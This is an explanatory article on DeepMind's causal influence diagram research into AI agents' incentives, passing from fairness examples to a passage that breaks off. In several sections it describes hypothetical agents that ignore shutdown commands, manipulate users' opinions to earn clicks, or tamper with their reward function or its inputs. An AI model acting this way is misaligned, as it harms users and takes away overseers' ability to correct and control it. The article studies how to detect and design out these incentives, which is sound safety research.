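# "Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams": DeepMind's research on the incentives of AI agents

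## What is a causal influence diagram, and what did the 2021 post report?

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. It shows what an agent decides, what it knows when it decides, what it is trying to achieve, and how its decision affects the rest of the world. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and at the universities of Oxford and Toronto use these diagrams to work out what an AI system has an incentive to do, often from the graph alone, with few assumptions about how the system works inside.

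In 2021 six of these researchers, Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey, Lewis Hammond, James Fox, Eric Langlois and Shane Legg, summarised about two years of the work in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a post on DeepMind's safety research blog that they cross-posted to the discussion forum LessWrong. The post starts from the concern that training might reward an agent for avoiding correction, manipulating its users or influencing its own learning. This can happen without any designer intending it, since training schemes often shape incentives in ways that nobody expected.

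The post brings together four papers. The central one, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), defines several kinds of incentive, proves rules for finding them in a graph, and applies the rules to fairness. The other three deal with people interrupting a learning agent, reward tampering (gaining reward by changing the process that produces it instead of doing the intended task), and games among several agents.

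### Building a diagram

The post's first example is a one-step Markov decision process. Markov decision processes are the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical reward. At each step the agent acts, and the probability of each possible next state of the environment depends only on the current state and the action.

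The one-step version has four variables: the state S1, the action A1, the next state S2 and the reward R2. In a made-up example, a controller runs a bedroom heater. S1 is whether the room is cold or warm at dawn. A1 is the controller's choice to switch the heater on or leave it off. S2 is whether the room is comfortable an hour later, and R2 is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't.

S1 and S2 are ordinary facts about the environment, so the diagram shows them as rounded chance nodes. A1 is a square, the shape for a decision. R2 is a diamond, the shape for a utility, which is a quantity the agent tries to maximize on average. Arrows run from S1 and A1 to S2, because the dawn temperature and the heater both affect whether the room ends up comfortable, and another arrow runs from S2 to R2. A dotted arrow from S1 to A1, called an information link, means that the agent knows S1 when it picks A1. Without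 this link, the diagram would describe a controller with no thermometer.

Now suppose that 60 per cent of dawns are cold and that the heater fails to start one time in five. A cold room becomes comfortable only if the heater runs, and a warm room stays comfortable only if it doesn't. A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into a decision. With two possible observations and two possible actions, four policies leave nothing to chance:

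| Policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| On when cold, off when warm | 0.88 |
| Always on | 0.56 |
| Always off | 0.40 |
| Off when cold, on when warm | 0.08 |

The expected reward in the top row is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88. The policy in that row is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected reward. Without the information link, the controller can't adapt to the morning, so the highest expected reward it can get is 0.56.

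A CID therefore specifies four things: the agent's decisions, its objectives, the causal relationships in its environment, and the limits on its information.

Words like "knows" and "objective" are meant in a weaker sense here than they might seem to be. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means they treat a system as an agent pursuing reward whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. A system may receive no reward after its training ends, yet it goes on acting as if it did. They acknowledge that a diagram of a rational agent won't reveal mistakes caused by limited reasoning or by inputs crafted to fool the system.

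A directed path should run from one variable to another exactly when an outside change to the first could affect the second. This rule excludes many graphs, but the person drawing the diagram still has to choose how finely to divide the world. The room's state could be a single node or separate nodes for air temperature, humidity and the condition of the heater.

### From a graph to a model

The heater diagram contains no numbers, so it would be the same graph if the heater never failed, or if nine dawns in ten were warm. The rules in *Agent Incentives* use only the graph to determine whether a diagram *admits* an incentive, which means that at least one model that fits the diagram has it. No choice of numbers can produce an incentive that the diagram doesn't admit, but whether an admitted incentive is actually present depends on the numbers.

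A diagram with its numbers filled in is a structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim"). Everitt and colleagues define a SCIM as a package ⟨G, E, F, P⟩:

- G is the CID.
- E contains an outside source of randomness for each variable. For the heater, the source for S1 is the overnight weather, and the source for S2 is whatever makes the heater fail.
- F contains a function for every variable except the decisions. The function fixes the variable's value from its parents in the graph (the nodes with arrows into it) and its own source of randomness.
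- P gives the probabilities of the random sources, which are independent of one another.

The decision has no function because the agent supplies it by choosing a policy π. Adding the policy completes the model and makes it a structural causal model, M_π = ⟨E, V, F ∪ {π}, P⟩, where V is the set of all the variables in the graph. Structural causal models are the framework that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about causes and counterfactuals, so everything in that framework applies to M_π.

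The most important piece is the intervention, written do(X = x) in Pearl's notation, which replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function alone. This is different from observing that X equals x. Under the optimal policy the heater is on only when the dawn was cold, so someone who sees it on can expect a comfortable room with probability 0.8. Someone who forces it on every morning, do(A1 = on), gets a comfortable room with probability 0.56, because forcing the switch doesn't make the dawn cold.

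Most of these elements are old. The decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed influence diagrams, which have decision and utility nodes, to help people make good decisions. The arrows in these diagrams need not be causal. Pearl's models have causal arrows but no decisions or utilities. Philip Dawid proposed a hybrid of the two in 2002, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Their own work differs mainly in using the diagrams to predict what a machine learning system will do once it has been trained towards an objective.

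### Why the arrows must be causal

Earlier writers on influence diagrams, notably David Heckerman and Ross Shachter, also imposed a causal condition, but a weaker one that constrained only what happens downstream of a decision. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* shows why this isn't enough by comparing two diagrams that have the same statistics under every policy but imply different incentives.

For example, suppose a dial D has the settings 0 and 1. A boiler X runs at the level set by the dial, though it could physically run at level 2. The utility U is the warmth of the house, which equals the boiler's level. The correct diagram has arrows from dial to boiler and from boiler to warmth. An incorrect diagram has arrows from the dial to both the boiler and the warmth, and none from boiler to warmth. You couldn't tell these diagrams apart from any record of dial settings, boiler levels and warmth,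 because the three numbers always match.

But if the boiler is forced to level 2, warmth in the correct diagram rises to 2, more than any dial setting can achieve, so the agent would gain from controlling the boiler. In the rival diagram, the boiler doesn't affect warmth, so an analyst using that diagram would wrongly conclude that the agent has no reason to control it.

The appendix makes a similar point about what an agent responds to. If the weather determines a barometer reading that the agent sees, changing the weather would change the reading and could change the agent's decision. If the arrow instead runs from the barometer to the weather, the statistics can stay the same, but changing the weather would no longer affect the decision. Value of information, which concerns only whether an observation would help, is the one incentive concept that doesn't need causal arrows.

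In the post, Everitt and colleagues go further and state that inferring incentives *requires* knowledge of the causal relationships. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) attributes this result to *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019), but that paper proves a somewhat different result.

They study people who adapt to an automated test. For example, a software company screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing builds skill, the test has led applicants to improve. If skilled people simply tend to contribute more, applicants have gamed the test without becoming more skilled. To design a test that produces improvement, the company has to know whether contributing leads to skill or skill leads to contributing.

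The proof assumes a procedure that, for any such problem, either returns a test that leads people to improve or reports that none exists. This procedure could be used to find the directions of the links in a causal graph when only the links themselves are known. For each link between X and Y, the query is for a test that improves Y when people can freely change only X. X causes Y if the procedure finds such a test, and Y causes X otherwise. One query per link recovers every direction in the graph, provided that some change to a cause can always improve its effect. Observational data alone can't determine these directions in general, so the procedure must contain causal knowledge from another source.

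This theorem is about designing incentives for people, while the post's claim is about identifying the incentives of artificial agents. Applying the theorem to that claim is a reasonable extrapolation. Miller and colleagues also stress that they have not shown incentive design to be computationally hard, only that it is unlikely to succeed without some form of causal reasoning. The boiler case seems to me to need no such extrapolation, and it supports the post's claim more directly, because the same records are compatible with different incentives and so can't identify the incentives on their own.

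Somebody therefore has to specify the arrows. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but reply that many arrows follow from design choices. Their reply is convincing for the arrows a designer controls, such as those that determine what the agent observes and what produces its reward, but less so for the arrows in between, which depend on how the world or a user reacts.

### Where the framework came from

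In his Oxford thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) recalls conversations with Everitt in 2019 about whether Pearl's causal models might be relevant to problems in AI safety. The first paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, came out that February. In it, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) considered only a single decision and examined what an agent would gain from observing and from controlling. In their running example, a system recommends a calorie intake based on a fitness tracker's step count. The system would gain from observing the user's physical activity directly, which it can't do, but not from an estimate of walking distance computed from the same step count.

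The paper with Kumar followed in June 2019 and drew a range of proposals for safe advanced AI as CIDs, so that readers could compare them. In two of the proposals, an agent learns what a human wants. The human's preferences determine the reward directly in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but affect it only through the human's feedback in reward modelling. This difference is obvious in the graphs, though a reader could easily miss it in a verbal description.

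By January 2020 the group had found a fault in its own definitions. As Carey and colleagues pointed out, the 2019 concepts counted things an agent could never bring about. A chess program would always have an "intervention incentive" on its opponent's immediate resignation, and a pilot would have an "observation incentive" for altitude even with the altitude sensors broken beyond repair. They added two narrower concepts, which cover only what an agent can actually respond to or influence, and they introduced the SCIM in order to define them. *Agent Incentives* then merged the two lines of work and changed several of the names:

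| Earlier name | Name since 2021 |
|---|---|
| Observation incentive (2019) | Value of information |
| Intervention incentive (2019) | Value of control |
| Response incentive (2020) | Response incentive |
| Control incentive (2020) | Instrumental control incentive |

Value of information and value of control were already established terms in decision analysis, so the change restored the standard vocabulary. The word "instrumental" distinguishes control that is a means to utility from influence that arises as a side effect.

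By this time, Carey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Everitt had founded the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose founding FHI dates to late 2020. The group now lists *Agent Incentives* as superseding both the 2019 single-decision preprint and the 2020 paper.

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python library that the group also wrote. It takes a list of arrows, with the decision and utility nodes marked, and reports which variables admit which incentives. If it is also given probabilities, it computes optimal policies and the effects of interventions. The paper's smallest example is a model that predicts an applicant's grade from a weak or strong application and scores 1 for a correct prediction. The library returns the expected answer, which is to predict a low grade for a weak application and a high grade for a strong one, with an expected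 utility of 1. The same code handles graphs where the answer is harder to see.

### Four questions about any variable

The theory asks four questions of a variable in a diagram. The heater supplies an answer to each:

- Value of information: could the agent do better by knowing the variable before deciding? Yes for S1, which raises the expected reward from 0.56 to 0.88; S2 and R2 come too late to know.
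- Response incentive: does every optimal policy change some decision when the variable changes? Yes for S1 only.
- Value of control: could the agent do better by setting the variable, whether or not it is able to? Yes for S1, S2 and R2; a dawn that was always warm would raise the expected reward to 1.
- Instrumental control incentive: does the agent's decision affect its utility by way of the variable? Yes for S2 and R2, and no for S1, which the heater cannot reach.

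## Which facts will an agent's decision respond to, and when is that unfair?

In the heater example, the dawn temperature has both value of information and a response incentive. A variable can have one without the other when it affects what the agent observes but is not itself observed. For example, a model without access to applicants' race can still give different answers because of it. *Agent Incentives* uses the distinction to work out when accurate prediction gives a system an incentive to make unfair decisions.

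### The two definitions

Write V*(M) for the highest expected utility that any policy can reach in a model M. A variable X has value of information if an information link from X to the decision D raises this maximum:

V*(M with X → D) > V*(M without X → D)

For the heater's dawn temperature the two sides differ by 0.32. The definition covers only variables that the decision doesn't affect.

A response incentive concerns how an agent's decision would change if a variable X were changed. Let ε be one outcome of all the random sources in the model, D(ε) the agent's decision under ε, and D_x(ε) its decision under the same ε if someone sets X to x. A policy responds to X if D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε) for at least one x and one ε. X has a response incentive if *every* optimal policy responds to it, because if even one did not, the agent could do as well as possible without responding to X.

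The agent keeps its old policy when X changes because it has no chance to notice the change and choose a new one. Everitt, Fox and colleagues call such changes post-policy interventions in a later post from the Causal Incentives Working Group.

### Finding useless observations

Both graphical rules depend on knowing when one variable can carry information about another. The standard test is d-separation, which Pearl and Thomas Verma published in 1988. It looks at every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and asks whether the things already known block it:

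- In a chain A → W → B, knowing W blocks the path. Once you know whether the bedroom is comfortable, the dawn temperature tells you nothing more about the reward.
- In a fork A ← W → B, knowing W also blocks the path. Two bedrooms in one street are cold on the same mornings, but if you know the overnight weather, one room tells you nothing more about the other.
- In a collider A → W ← B, the path is blocked until you learn W or something that W affects. Dawn temperature and heater faults are unrelated. But if the heater was switched on and the room still ended up uncomfortable, learning that the dawn was cold reveals that the heater failed.

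If the known variables block every path between A and B, then A and B are statistically independent given those variables, in every model that fits the graph.

An observation is *requisite* if some path still connects it to a utility downstream of the decision when the decision and all the other observations are known. In symbols, an observation X is nonrequisite if

X ⊥ U_D | (Pa_D ∪ {D}) \ {X}

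where Pa_D is the set of observations, U_D is the set of utilities downstream of D, and ⊥ means "d-separated from". The decision counts as known in order to block the path X → D → U, which exists for any observation, however useless. Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the *minimal reduction* of the diagram.

Everitt and colleagues prove two rules for diagrams with one decision:

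- Value of information: add a link from X to the decision. The original diagram admits value of information for X exactly when X is requisite in the new diagram.
- Response incentive: the diagram admits one on X exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision.

In 2020, Carey and colleagues stated the second rule as three conditions: X affects some observation, the decision affects some utility, and that observation is informative about that utility given everything else the agent knows.

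Both rules are sound, meaning that when a rule excludes an incentive, no model that fits the diagram has it. They are also complete, meaning that when a rule doesn't exclude an incentive, at least one such model has it, so no rule that uses only the graph could be sharper. The first rule has been known to be sound since the 1990s. *Agent Incentives* gives what its authors believe to be the first correct proof of completeness, a result that two other groups reached independently in 2020.

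### Predicting grades

The paper's main example is a university that predicts applicants' grades to decide whom to admit. The predictor's inputs are each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its predictions. In this hypothetical population, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the quality of their education, which affects their grade. Gender affects neither school nor grade.

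Gender is nonrequisite because it is connected to accuracy only through the prediction. High school is requisite because it is informative about the grade. The minimal reduction therefore removes the link from gender to the prediction and keeps the link from high school. This leaves the directed path race → high school → predicted grade, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

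The paper gives no numbers, so this example uses invented ones. Race is 0 or 1 with equal chance. High school is also 0 or 1 and matches race with probability 0.8. The grade is 1 (high) or 0 (low) and matches the high school with probability 0.9. The best policy predicts the grade that matches the school and is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if it had to guess without knowing the school.

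| | School visible | School hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Best accuracy if race is revealed as well | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Does race have value of information? | No | Yes |
| Does race have a response incentive? | Yes | No |

When the predictor has the school as an input, race would add no useful information. But a change of race could still change the prediction by changing the school. The paper's proposed redesign removes this response by hiding the school from the predictor. Race then becomes useful for prediction, because it is the best remaining clue to the school (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74).

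These results depend on the numbers in the example, whereas the graph shows only which incentives are possible. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of students from one school and 60 per cent from the other get high grades, with equal numbers from each. The school is still informative, but a high grade is now the best guess for every student. Accuracy is therefore 0.75 with or without the school, and the response incentive on race disappears, although the graph is unchanged. Completeness also needed its own proof for this reason, since a d-connected observation can be statistically informative and still make no difference to the best decision.

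### Why the response rule holds

The proof that the response rule is sound uses the lemma that every model has an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. Such a policy can be built from any optimal policy by always giving it the same possible values for the nonrequisite observations, whatever their true values are. The new policy does just as well, because the nonrequisite observations carry no information about utility given the decision and the requisite observations. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to the decision, a change in X can't affect anything this policy uses. At least one optimal policy therefore doesn't respond to X, so X has no response incentive.

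To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which every optimal policy must respond to a variable X. In a simple case, a hidden coin S is 1 or −1 with equal chance, and the agent earns D × S, where D is its decision, so it wants D to match S. It sees only W = X × S. Normally X is 1, so W equals S and the agent earns 1 every time by copying W. Forcing X to 0 makes W equal 0 whatever the coin shows, and the agent's average earnings fall to 0. If its decisions had stayed the same, it would still have earned 1 every time, so changing X must have changed at least one decision.

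Diagrams with colliders need more coins. Each extra observation shows only whether two neighbouring coins match, and the agent has to multiply all its observations together to work out the value of the coin that determines its reward.

### When a response is unfair

Everitt and colleagues mention fairness in the 2021 post only as a direction for further research. The analysis is in *Agent Incentives*, and it uses a definition that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A policy π is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute A if

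P_π(D_a′ = d | pa, a) = P_π(D = d | pa, a)

for every decision d, every pair of attribute values a and a′, and every set of observations pa that can occur together with a. In the university's case, take all the applicants of one race who look the same to the predictor. Had their race been different, with whatever consequences that had for their schooling, the predictor should have given the same answers with the same probabilities.

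*Agent Incentives* proves that *all* optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. For unfairness to be possible, there only needs to be a directed path from the attribute to the decision. A badly trained predictor could mark women down because gender is one of its inputs, but this would not make it more accurate. The most accurate predictor is unfair with respect to race, so better training won't remove that unfairness.

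In the illustration, hiding the school cuts the predictor's accuracy from 0.9 to 0.5, which makes the predictor useless. An entrance test wouldn't solve the problem either, because the result would depend on education, and therefore on school and race. Kusner and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off between accuracy and fairness in an unfair world, and they value causal models for making it explicit.

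Some people would say the university isn't being unfair when it takes schooling into account. Path-specific fairness allows for this view by treating only influence along certain paths as unfair. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) recounts the case of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where the original analysis treated a direct effect of gender on admission as unfair and an effect through the applicant's choice of department as fair. The graph can't determine which paths are unfair. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes this as a decision for institutions.

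### Getting the graph right

All of this requires a correct causal graph. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) warn that a notion of fairness that conflicts with the real causal relationships can produce misleading and undesirable results. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) notes that full causal graphs are rarely available, and several methods try to work without one. For credit decisions, *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) matches people of similar merit across demographic groups and checks whether the explanations for the decisions about them agree. *CAFP* (2026) runs a model with each value of the protected attribute and averages the two predictions. Because CAFP doesn't model causal pathways, it wouldn't remove an influence that passes through the high school.

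Another shortcut, making predictions statistically independent of the attribute, does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. It would if independence in the data always meant that no open path connected the two variables. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) finds that such methods barely improved counterfactual fairness on two collections of face photographs.

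Even the right graph doesn't show how many people are affected. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes a measure that counts how many predictions switch when the attribute changes. In the grade illustration, a change of race might move every applicant to the other school, so every prediction would switch. Or the school might depend on race for only 60 per cent of applicants, while the other 40 per cent would attend the same school regardless, and half of those happen to be at the school that matches their race. Then only 60 per cent of predictions would switch. Race has a response incentive in both cases, and the records look identical because school matches race 80 per cent of the time in each.

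### Can anyone intervene on race?

A more basic objection is that "had their race been different" may not describe a definite change. Some statisticians hold that a variable can be a cause only if somebody could in principle manipulate it. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, whose 2018 article Ashurst and colleagues cite, argues that one couldn't switch a person's race while leaving the rest of their life in place, because schooling, neighbourhood and treatment by others are part of what race means in a society, not merely effects of it.

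One reply is to intervene on something narrower, such as the name on an application. That change is well defined, and researchers can test its effects by experiment. But changing the name leaves the applicant's high school the same, so the test misses the path that the grade example shows. Another reply is to use a concept that needs no intervention on race, such as value of information. The table shows, however, that value of information can be absent when the predictor is counterfactually unfair and present when it isn't. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the response incentive, which the fairness theorem depends on.

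### Unfairness that isn't in the data

Ashurst and colleagues offer a measure that avoids the problem, at least in its basic form. It compares group averages, although somebody still has to sort people into groups, which they acknowledge is difficult both practically and ethically. They take the gap between two groups' average predictions and subtract the gap between their average labels, the true outcomes that the predictor is meant to match:

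introduced total variation = |gap in predictions| − |gap in labels|

A positive result means the predictor has widened the gap. In the grade illustration, 74 per cent of one race and 26 per cent of the other get high grades, a gap of 0.48. The most accurate predictor gives high predictions to 80 and 20 per cent, a gap of 0.60, so it widens the gap by 0.12.

In the paper's first example, which is more extreme, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a test from whether they studied maths or statistics. Maths graduates pass 51 per cent of the time and statistics graduates 49 per cent. Because 80 per cent of the men but only 20 per cent of the women studied maths, the men's actual pass rate is 1.2 percentage points higher. If the model is scored only on whether each prediction is right, it does best by predicting that every maths graduate will pass and every statistics graduate will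 fail, which widens the gap to 60 points. If it is scored on squared error instead, the best predictions are the pass rates themselves, 51 and 49 per cent, and the gap returns to 1.2 points. Using a cut-off to turn these probabilities into yes-or-no decisions can widen the gap again.

Minimising squared error doesn't always stop a predictor from introducing a gap between groups. In another example, men and women are equally musical and do equally well on a final music test, but the initial test used for prediction fails 10 per cent of talented women and no talented men. The predictor can't distinguish fails caused by low aptitude from fails caused by the biased test, so it introduces a gap of 0.04 between men and women where the labels have none. Adding the applicant's gender as an input removes the gap. The predicted score rises from 0.1 to 0.14 for women who failed the initial test and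 drops from 0.905 to 0.903 for women who passed.

Ashurst and colleagues prove that this remedy works in general for squared error and similar penalties. An optimal predictor that sees the sensitive attribute has no incentive to widen the gap. If the attribute is hidden, such an incentive can arise only when the diagram admits value of information for the attribute. Value of information therefore matters more to fairness here than it did in the 2021 paper. The two papers can also give a designer conflicting advice, since the 2021 paper recommends removing an input and this one recommends adding one.

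They also extend the analysis to particular paths, which *Agent Incentives* had left for later. Suppose human reviewers value maths and statistics degrees equally, at 5 points, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. A model that sees only the degree learns to give mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4, because 80 per cent of the mathematicians are men and 80 per cent of the statisticians are women. The model is using the degree, which seemed a fair criterion, as a stand-in for gender. The gap between men's and women's average scores shrinks from 2 points to 0.72, so a check of those averages alone would show an improvement.

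To test how often an incentive that the graph allows is actually present, the same researchers generated 1,000 random models that met each of their two graphical conditions for introduced variation. A gap of more than 0.01 appeared in 20 per cent of the models scored on right and wrong answers and in 16 per cent of those with the better-behaved penalties. Real systems aren't random draws, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that an incentive the graph allows will often be absent.

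### Responding to a shutdown command

Designers want an agent to respond to a shutdown command. *Agent Incentives* mentions this use only briefly, but the same rule applies. Suppose a supervisor orders a robot to stop whenever she sees danger, and danger lowers the robot's utility. If the robot can't see the danger itself, the command is requisite and the diagram admits a response incentive on it. If the robot's sensors already report everything she sees, and disobedience carries no penalty of its own, the command adds nothing, so it is nonrequisite and some optimal policy ignores it.

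A response incentive also doesn't guarantee the right response. For example, a robot that sped up whenever it heard the command would still be responding to it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in the later post that the graph can only show whether an agent has an incentive to respond.

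## What will an agent try to control, and can a redesign stop reward tampering?

A response incentive concerns how the world influences an agent, whereas manipulation concerns how an agent influences the world. The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that chooses which posts to show a user and earns reward for clicks. Its designers want it to show posts that suit the user's interests, without polarising the user to get more clicks.

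In the diagram, the posts affect the user's clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions.

### Usefulness and ability

A variable X has value of control if the agent could do better by choosing the function g that sets X, as well as its own policy π:

max over π and g of E[U with g setting X] > max over π of E[U]

A diagram admits value of control for X exactly when its minimal reduction (the diagram without its useless information links) has a directed path from X to a utility. The path may run through the decision. For example, a heater with a faulty thermometer would gain from an accurate one, because better information leads to better decisions.

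In the recommender diagram, every variable except the decision meets this condition, including the opinions the user held before the system showed them anything. The system can't change those opinions, so the narrower instrumental control incentive is the better warning of manipulation.

Everitt and colleagues define it with a nested counterfactual, which is one "what if" inside another. Let X_d be the value that X would take if the decision were d. Then U_{X_d} is the utility if X took that value while the agent's actual decision stayed the same. Given the observations pa, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*,

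E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa]

for some alternative decision d.

Suppose a political post (D = 1) polarises the user (O = 1) and a neutral post (D = 0) doesn't (O = 0). Suppose also that the click rate, using invented numbers, is 0.4 + 0.3·O − 0.1·D. The −0.1·D term means the user finds the political post slightly less appealing in itself.

| | Click rate with the post's real effect on opinion | Click rate with opinion held at 0 |
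|---|---|---|
| Political post | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Neutral post | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The system does best by showing the political post. If it still showed that post but the user's opinion were what the neutral post would have produced, the click rate would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

A diagram admits this incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. If no path leads from the decision to X, X_d is the same for every d. If no path leads from X to a utility, changing X does not affect the agent's utility. If the full path exists, one can build a model in which each variable on it copies the one before, so that all of the agent's utility depends on X.

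An agent can have an instrumental control incentive without intent. In his thesis, Carey compares the incentive with a definition of intent from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, under which an agent intends an outcome if some worse policy would do at least as well as its own were that outcome guaranteed. With polarisation guaranteed, the neutral post would get 0.7, which beats 0.6, so the system shows the political post in order to polarise. If the political post were slightly *more* appealing in itself, making the last term +0.1·D, it would get 0.8, and the neutral post with guaranteed polarisation would still get only 0.7. Opinion has an instrumental control incentive in this version too, but the system would choose the political post even if it gained nothing by polarising anyone.

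### Taking opinion out of the objective

*Agent Incentives* proposes to reward the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separate model predicts what the user would click on if they still had their original opinions. The diagram then has no path from the influenced opinions to the reward. In the first illustration, the system now compares 0.3 for the political post with 0.4 for the neutral one, so it shows the neutral one.

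*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this idea into a general method. A path-specific objective leaves out a decision's effects through chosen variables. The designer picks a default action, works out what values those variables would take under it, and scores every other action as if the variables had those values.

The method is meant for "delicate" parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. Few people would want to specify which beliefs a recommender system should reward, and it may be simpler to give it no reason to change them.

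In the smallest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and gets 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay on the path, so it takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short way, because it still responds to where the person actually is.

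They also tried the method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones cause more because they show people the same topics repeatedly. The method therefore also requires what Farquhar and his co-authors call stability, which means that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They know of no general way to prove that a system is stable.

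### Influence without an incentive

The version with +0.1·D shows how the redesign can fail. With opinion held at 0, the political post scores 0.5 and the neutral post 0.4, so the redesigned system shows the political post. The user becomes polarised, even though polarisation adds nothing to the system's score.

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman made a related but more damaging criticism of the redesign as it appeared in the 2020 paper. Their example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players. Losing to a strong opponent with an expensive weapon persuades the player to buy one. To prevent this, the designer has the system predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons hadn't changed.

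This works if the choice is between a plain sword and a flashy, equally good one, because the player learns the same thing about swordplay from either opponent. But if the expensive weapon is a mace, a player who loses to it comes to rate maces more highly and also learns how to use one. The system has no data on players who have learned about maces but kept their old ranking, so it can't check what they would buy. It may have learned to predict purchases from players' knowledge instead of their ranking, since either model fits the data. If it has, resetting the ranking changes nothing and the system keeps promoting the mace.

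The recommender has the same problem. In the first illustration, political posts always polarise and neutral posts never do, so the records contain only two click rates, 0.6 and 0.4. The figure of 0.3 that made the redesign work comes from a formula that a real designer wouldn't have. A model in which opinion has no effect and political posts get 0.2 more clicks fits the records just as well, and a system that relied on it would choose the political post. *Agent Incentives* suggests training the prediction model on posts that users see one at a time. That would remove the influence of earlier posts, but not a post's own influence on the user before the click.

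Everitt agreed that an agent may still influence a variable that has no control incentive, especially when the variable is statistically related to the utility. He wrote that the concept captures only an agent's instrumental goals, which was why it was renamed. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Everitt conceded that there might be subtleties, and the 2021 post lists the criticism among the limitations still to be analysed.

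Armstrong's answer seems right. Everitt's reply covers the +0.1 version, where the system calculates its objective correctly and polarises the user anyway, but in the mace example the calculation itself goes wrong. The theorem still holds, since it concerns an agent that is optimal for the redesigned objective, but a designer may have no way to compute that objective. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments alone can't determine the quantities their method needs, except for effects within one time step. Carey points to work by Micah Carroll and others that, under added assumptions, recovers users' hidden opinions from gradual shifts in their behaviour.

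For side effects, Carey and his co-authors define a broader concept. There is an impact incentive on a variable W, relative to a baseline policy π′, if every optimal policy π moves W by more than a threshold c in at least one possible outcome ε of the random sources:

E[δ(W_π(ε), W_π′(ε))] > c

Here δ measures distance. In the +0.1 version, if the baseline is "always show the neutral post", the redesigned system moves opinion from 0 to 1, so opinion has an impact incentive but no instrumental control incentive.

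A diagram admits an impact incentive on a variable W when the decision has directed paths to both W and some utility. The path to a utility exists whenever the decision matters to the agent, so in practice the rule excludes only variables the agent can't affect. This makes the graph less useful for ruling out a harm than the definition is for describing one.

A designer who wants to limit side effects can add an impact measure, a penalty for moving a variable away from its baseline. If the system earns real clicks in the +0.1 version, any penalty above 0.4 for polarising the user makes the neutral post the better choice. But the penalty also creates a path from opinion to utility, which gives the system an instrumental control incentive to keep the user's opinion where it was. In a later post from the Causal Incentives Working Group, Ward, Everitt and colleagues warn that such a system may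 try to stop people from developing new interests. A path-specific objective avoids this, but doesn't prevent echo chambers from forming as a side effect. Carey suggests using an impact measure when the designer wants the system to actively protect users, for instance from other people's extremist content.

These distinctions also depend on what the analyst counts as the agent. Carey credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with an example about Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the agent is the whole learning system, it has an instrumental control incentive on the future state of its environment. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, the future state is a side effect, even though the machine and any harm it does are the same.

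### Tampering with the reward

In reward tampering, the delicate variable is the process that produces the reward. The 2021 post distinguishes three forms. An agent might rewrite the code of its reward function (often called wireheading), influence the people whose feedback trains that function, or corrupt the function's inputs. For example, a self-driving car would corrupt its inputs if it exploited a fault in its GPS receiver to make it seem that it had arrived.

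Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyze reward tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which the philosophy journal *Synthese* published in 2021. Their diagram includes the state S_t and the agent's reward function RF_t at each time step t, and the reward is R_t = R(S_t; RF_t). An action can raise the reward either by improving the state, as the designer intended (A1 → S2 → R2), or by changing the reward function (A1 → RF2 → R2).

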